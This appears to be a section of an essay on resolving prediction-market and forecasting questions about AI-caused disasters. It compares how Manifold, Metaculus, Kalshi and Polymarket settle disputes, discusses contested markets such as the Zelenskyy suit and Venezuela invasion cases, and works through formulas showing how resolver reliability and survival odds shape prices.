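Resolution criteria can specify the threshold, the causal test and the method of counting, but someone still has to apply them to a real accident. In the earlier bridge example, an AI system produced a design with a hidden error, a licensed engineer approved it, and the collapse killed 120 people. If the forecasting question is whether AI "caused" at least 100 deaths, a fair-minded resolver could answer either way. The outcome therefore depends on who the resolver is and how they handle borderline cases.

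### Creators, staff, voters, reports and panels

Manifold's moderators leave a creator's defensible rulings alone, so one creator could call the collapse an AI disaster, another could blame the engineer, and both rulings would stand. Creators may also bet in their own markets. Under Manifold's guidance for moderators, a creator who gains a lot from an ambiguous ruling gets only a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious.

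A market can also resolve N/A, which cancels it and returns everyone's mana. This looks neutral, but it changes what the price means. Nobody wins or loses if the market resolves N/A, so traders can ignore that possibility, and the fair price is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a clear AI disaster, a 15% chance of a borderline one that would resolve N/A, and a 75% chance of neither. The price should be 10/85, or about 12%, which doesn't show that a borderline disaster is more likely than a clear one. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, Manifold users discuss paying out instead at a fair estimate of the probability that the creator would have ruled Yes. If that estimate were 40% for the bridge, each Yes share would pay 40% of its full value. The market's own price could be used as the estimate, but one user warned that this fails if traders expect it,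 presumably because they could push the price in their favour.

On Metaculus, only staff can resolve public questions. They can decline to answer in two ways, neither of which affects forecasters' scores. They resolve a question as Ambiguous if it is unclear what happened, as with the origin of COVID-19. They annul it if the facts are clear but the wording does not settle the answer, which is probably what they would do with the bridge. Metaculus tells question writers that staff usually reject a question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important. That is enough time to look up an official finding, but not to read an accident report and judge what caused the accident.

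Staff also decide how questions resolve at Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post about prediction markets, describes Kalshi's market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The market depended on figures from a major news source. The *New York Times* published a number within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi used the first. Death tolls often rise for days after a disaster, so using the first published toll could resolve a question before rescuers had found most of the victims.

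Polymarket, where people bet real money using cryptocurrency, settles disputes by a vote. According to Polymarket's documentation, a user proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post an equal bond. If someone does, a second proposal follows, and if someone disputes that too, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome. A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve.

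The ballots are secret, and voters in the minority pay a penalty, as DL News explains. Everyone therefore tries to vote with the majority. This usually favours the truth, because each voter expects the others to choose it. But the bridge has no obvious right answer, so voters would look for another signal, such as an earlier ruling or a hint from Polymarket. In March 2025, UMA holders were leaning towards Yes in a vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. According to Astral Codex Ten, a Polymarket employee recommended No two minutes before the end, saw that voters had no time to switch, and changed the recommendation to Yes. The final vote was 99% Yes, although the two countries had not reached a full agreement.

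Some voters also have money at stake. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, reported in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), found that at least one voter had a direct stake in the outcome in about one in five disputes. One voter who regularly had such stakes told the newspaper that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

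A question can avoid most of this by naming an official report or data source. The resolver then only has to read it, but the investigators may never address the forecasting question. A report on the bridge might list the design error and the failed inspection without ranking them. A named source can also be wrong. Polymarket relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, for a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Astral Codex Ten reports that a few hours before the market resolved, the institute's map showed a Russian capture that had not happened. Polymarket resolved the market Yes. The false advance then disappeared from the map, and the institute called its addition "unapproved".

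Finally, a platform can appoint a panel in advance. Metaculus assigns a Resolution Council, which can be one person or several, to questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The council is meant to make ambiguous resolutions less likely, so it would try to rule on the bridge instead of annulling the question. Its members could read the whole accident report and ask engineers whether a human designer would have made the same mistake.

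### A suit and an invasion

Two disputes on Polymarket show how people can agree about what happened and still fight over the answer.

In 2025, Polymarket users traded $242 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. Zelenskyy had linked wearing a suit to the end of the war, so Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* describes a bet on the suit as essentially a bet on peace. The question would resolve Yes if he was photographed or filmed "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June, and the resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting".

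On 24 June, Zelenskyy attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that appeared to be made from the same fabric, though Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* notes that the cut was less traditional than classic Western tailoring. The photographs were public, but traders disputed whether the outfit counted as a suit. UMA holders voted on the dispute three times, and each time about 93% of the voting power went against Yes, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market resolved No on 8 July.

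Traders who had bet Yes pointed to reputable news articles that called the outfit a suit, and some accused large token holders of manipulating the vote. *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket “Zelenskyy Suit” Market*, an anonymous complaint, argues that the rules mentioned no style of suit and did not allow voters to interpret the word. Defenders of the ruling replied that the Yes side had to show a consensus, and that mixed reporting did not establish one (Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "No" Side* collects their arguments). They could also cite a precedent from May, when the same question resolved No after Zelenskyy wore a similar outfit (The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*). The menswear writer Derek Guy told *Wired* that the June outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it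 as one.

The defenders have the better argument, because the rules made the answer depend on what reporters agreed on, not on tailoring. But the 93% majorities are weak evidence that the case was clear, because a few large holders can cast most of the votes and the penalty gives doubters a reason to vote with the side they expect to win.

The second dispute was about whether the United States would invade Venezuela by 31 January 2026. An invasion counted only if the United States began "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". On 3 January, American forces bombed Venezuela, seized President Nicolás Maduro at his compound in Caracas and took him away. Quartz puts the death toll at 75. President Trump then announced that the United States would "run" the country.

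Polymarket published a clarification that Trump's statement did not by itself turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion. The price fell below 5%, and the market resolved No. Boing Boing's *Polymarket refuses to pay $10.5 million in Venezuela “invasion” bets* quotes a trader who called it "plainly absurd" not to count the kidnapping of a head of state as an invasion.

The ordinary meaning of "invasion" favours that trader, but the criteria set a narrower test. The soldiers presumably controlled Maduro's compound for a while, and the compound is a portion of Venezuela. But they took it to reach Maduro, and "intended" most naturally refers to the purpose of the offensive. Trump's promise to run the country is a stronger argument for Yes, because it is evidence that he intended to control all of Venezuela. Polymarket had to decide how seriously to take the promise, and thought Trump's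 reference to talks with the Venezuelan government made it less convincing. No seems somewhat more reasonable than Yes.

Another Polymarket question, on whether Maduro would be in American custody by the same date, was much easier to answer. Under the wording reproduced by the data site Struct, any physical detention by American personnel counted, "regardless of location or duration". The raid plainly met that test, whatever Trump intended.

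A complete film of the bridge collapse would not show whether the AI caused it, just as no film of the raid could show its purpose. Documents or witnesses can establish whether someone is in custody, and questions about AI disasters should likewise depend on things that can be established this way. The test suggested for the Tempe crash does this by relying on the findings of an official report. Under a similar test, the bridge collapse would count if investigators found that the AI had made an error without which at least 100 of the dead would probably have survived, even though the engineer had signed the plans. Deciding what would "probably" have happened still takes judgement, but engineers can calculate whether a stronger joint would have held.

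The author should also settle the foreseeable hard cases before anyone bets. Polymarket issued its clarification on Venezuela after the raid, so it was closer to a ruling on that event than a rule set in advance. *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World* objects that UMA voters apply updates issued after people placed their bets.

### What a price means when the ruling may be wrong

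A price is a forecast of the ruling, which may differ from what happened. If E is an AI disaster of the kind that a reader cares about, then

P(Yes) = P(E) × P(ruled Yes given E) + P(no E) × P(ruled Yes given no E)

Suppose that a trader sees a 30% chance of a disaster. The trader expects the resolver to recognise a real disaster 60% of the time, and to declare one wrongly 2% of the time when there has been none. The probability of a Yes is

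0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.18 + 0.014 = 19.4%

So this trader should bet No if the price is 25%, despite believing that the chance of a disaster is 30%.

A reader who sees only the price has to infer the probability of the disaster from it, and that estimate depends heavily on how reliable the resolver is. The table assumes a price of 19.4% and a 2% chance of a false Yes.

| Chance that the resolver recognises a real disaster | Probability of a disaster that the price implies |
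|---|---|
| 40% | 46% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 90% | 20% |

False Yes rulings matter most when the disaster is unlikely. If its probability is 1%, the same resolver gives a price of about 2.6%, and more than three quarters of that comes from the chance of a false Yes. A false Yes is hard to imagine for a billion deaths, because everyone would know whether that many people had died. It is easier to imagine for ten million, since people could wrongly blame AI for a natural pandemic that killed that many.

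### Evidence that arrives late

UMA holders settle a dispute within a week, but accident investigators can take years. In late November, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into the Minab strike. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred asked whether people would attribute an infrastructure disaster to an AI cyberattack. Their question closed on 31 December 2024 and resolved 15 days later. If hackers had struck in the last week of December, investigators would have had about two weeks to discover that the hackers had used AI.

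A 2026 dispute concerned this kind of delay. Polymarket had asked whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. The original rules required a sale by the deadline but did not explicitly require an announcement by then. Strategy then disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. According to COIN360, the price of Yes rose from around 10% to 80% after the disclosure, then fell below one cent when Polymarket issued a clarification, and the market resolved No. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that two traders sued Polymarket in July.

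The same thing could happen if an AI system killed 150 people in December and its developer admitted this in February. AI companies hold the logs of what their systems did, and governments hold the records of military strikes. Both may have a lot to lose from a finding that AI caused the deaths, so the most damaging evidence is likely to come out last. Without lying, a company could make a question resolve No when it should have resolved Yes, by withholding its logs until after the resolution.

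### Making the ruling more reliable

The simplest remedy is to set a later deadline for the evidence than for the disaster, as the criteria suggested for the December blackout do. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes a Polymarket market with such a rule, on whether an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more would strike before August 2025. If one struck in time but was missing from the official American list, the market could stay open for another week, after which other credible sources could settle it. An AI disaster would need an extension of years. Waiting longer makes the ruling more accurate, but it also gives traders even less reason to correct a wrong price. Metaculus can change a mistaken resolution and recalculate the scores, but a market that has paid out real money can't easily get it back.

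Extra time does not help if the evidence never appears, so a question also needs a default outcome. Usually, the question resolves No unless somebody publishes a specified finding by the final date. This reduces false alarms but misses disasters that a company or government hides. In the example above, suppose this default lowers the chance of recognising a real disaster from 60% to 45%, and the chance of a false Yes from 2% to 0.5%. The price falls from 19.4% to 13.9%, although the danger is the same. That is acceptable if the title makes clear that the question is about a proven disaster. If the default is N/A, the price excludes the unsolved cases.

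A resolution council can make better use of incomplete evidence. If each of five members has a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But their errors would often not be independent, because all five would lack the same unpublished logs. A majority vote also doesn't help if the members disagree about what "caused" means. The council could reduce that disagreement by publishing rulings on a dozen invented cases, such as the bridge and the hospital dosing program, before forecasting begins. Forecasters would then know roughly how the members think. The rulings would also help keep the council consistent if its membership changes, since some members may have died or lost interest by 2040 and Metaculus can choose replacements.

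Language models could do some of this work cheaply. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions and resolves them with about 95% accuracy. But a 5% error rate is high for rare disasters, and a model cannot read logs that nobody has released. It would also be unwise to use a company's model to decide whether that company's product had killed people.

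Another remedy is to ask a cluster of questions, as Tetlock proposed, that differ only in the causal test. Suppose forecasters give a 40% chance to a disaster to which AI contributed, 25% to one that would not have happened without AI, and 10% to one that also had AI as its main cause. If every event that passes a stricter test also passes the looser ones, there is a 15% chance that some disaster will pass the second test but none will pass the third. A reader who thinks the bridge should count can use the 25% figure, and one who blames the engineer can use the 10% figure. The drawback is that an already small number of forecasters must divide their attention among three questions.

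### When the winners cannot collect

None of these remedies helps if a disaster destroys the market or kills the traders. Suppose that a trader cares only about money they will be able to spend. Let p be the trader's probability of the disaster, and s the chance that, if it happens, the trader is alive and the money is still accessible and worth something. If the trader is dead or money is worthless, a winning share is no better than a losing one, so those outcomes work like N/A and drop out of the calculation. The highest price worth paying for Yes is

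p × s / (p × s + 1 − p)

For a trader who thinks the disaster has a 20% chance, this gives:

| Chance of collecting after the disaster | Highest price worth paying for Yes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 0% (human extinction) | 0% |

If anything, the formula overstates the price of Yes, because people who expect a catastrophe may prefer to spend their money beforehand. It implies that prices would fall as the death toll rose, even if traders thought all the disasters equally likely. The 7% price in ScroogeMcDuck's thinly traded market on a billion deaths would fit a belief of about 13% if traders thought they had an even chance of collecting if the disaster happened.

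A private bet can avoid the problem if the sceptic pays first. For example, the sceptic gives a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist repays $110 in 2040 if humanity is still here. Ignoring interest, the pessimist expects to gain if the chance of extinction is above about 9%. But the sceptic has to trust that somebody who expected the world to end will have kept enough money to repay.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Organisers can score these predictions as soon as all the forecasts are in, without waiting for the outcome. This gives participants a reason to think carefully even about events that would prevent any later payment. The Forecasting Research Institute used the method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 debating risks such as human extinction.

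The method assumes that skilled forecasters who think hard will converge on the truth, because the truth is the best guide to what the others will conclude. UMA's voting system relies on the same idea. But the tournament's groups did not converge. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert in the field put it at 3%. A participant could therefore score well by predicting either figure, depending on which group the organisers used as the standard.

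The people who did best at predicting others' forecasts also gave the lowest estimates of the risk from AI. Better forecasters may worry less about AI, or people who shared the majority's view may have found it easier to predict. Superforecasters' good records are also weaker evidence here, because they earned them on questions that resolved within a few years at most. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, considers superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, is still a reasonable choice for extinction, because nobody would survive to be rewarded for predicting it. For a disaster that kills 100 or 10,000 people, forecasters will be alive to learn what happened, so it is better to score them on a council's ruling.
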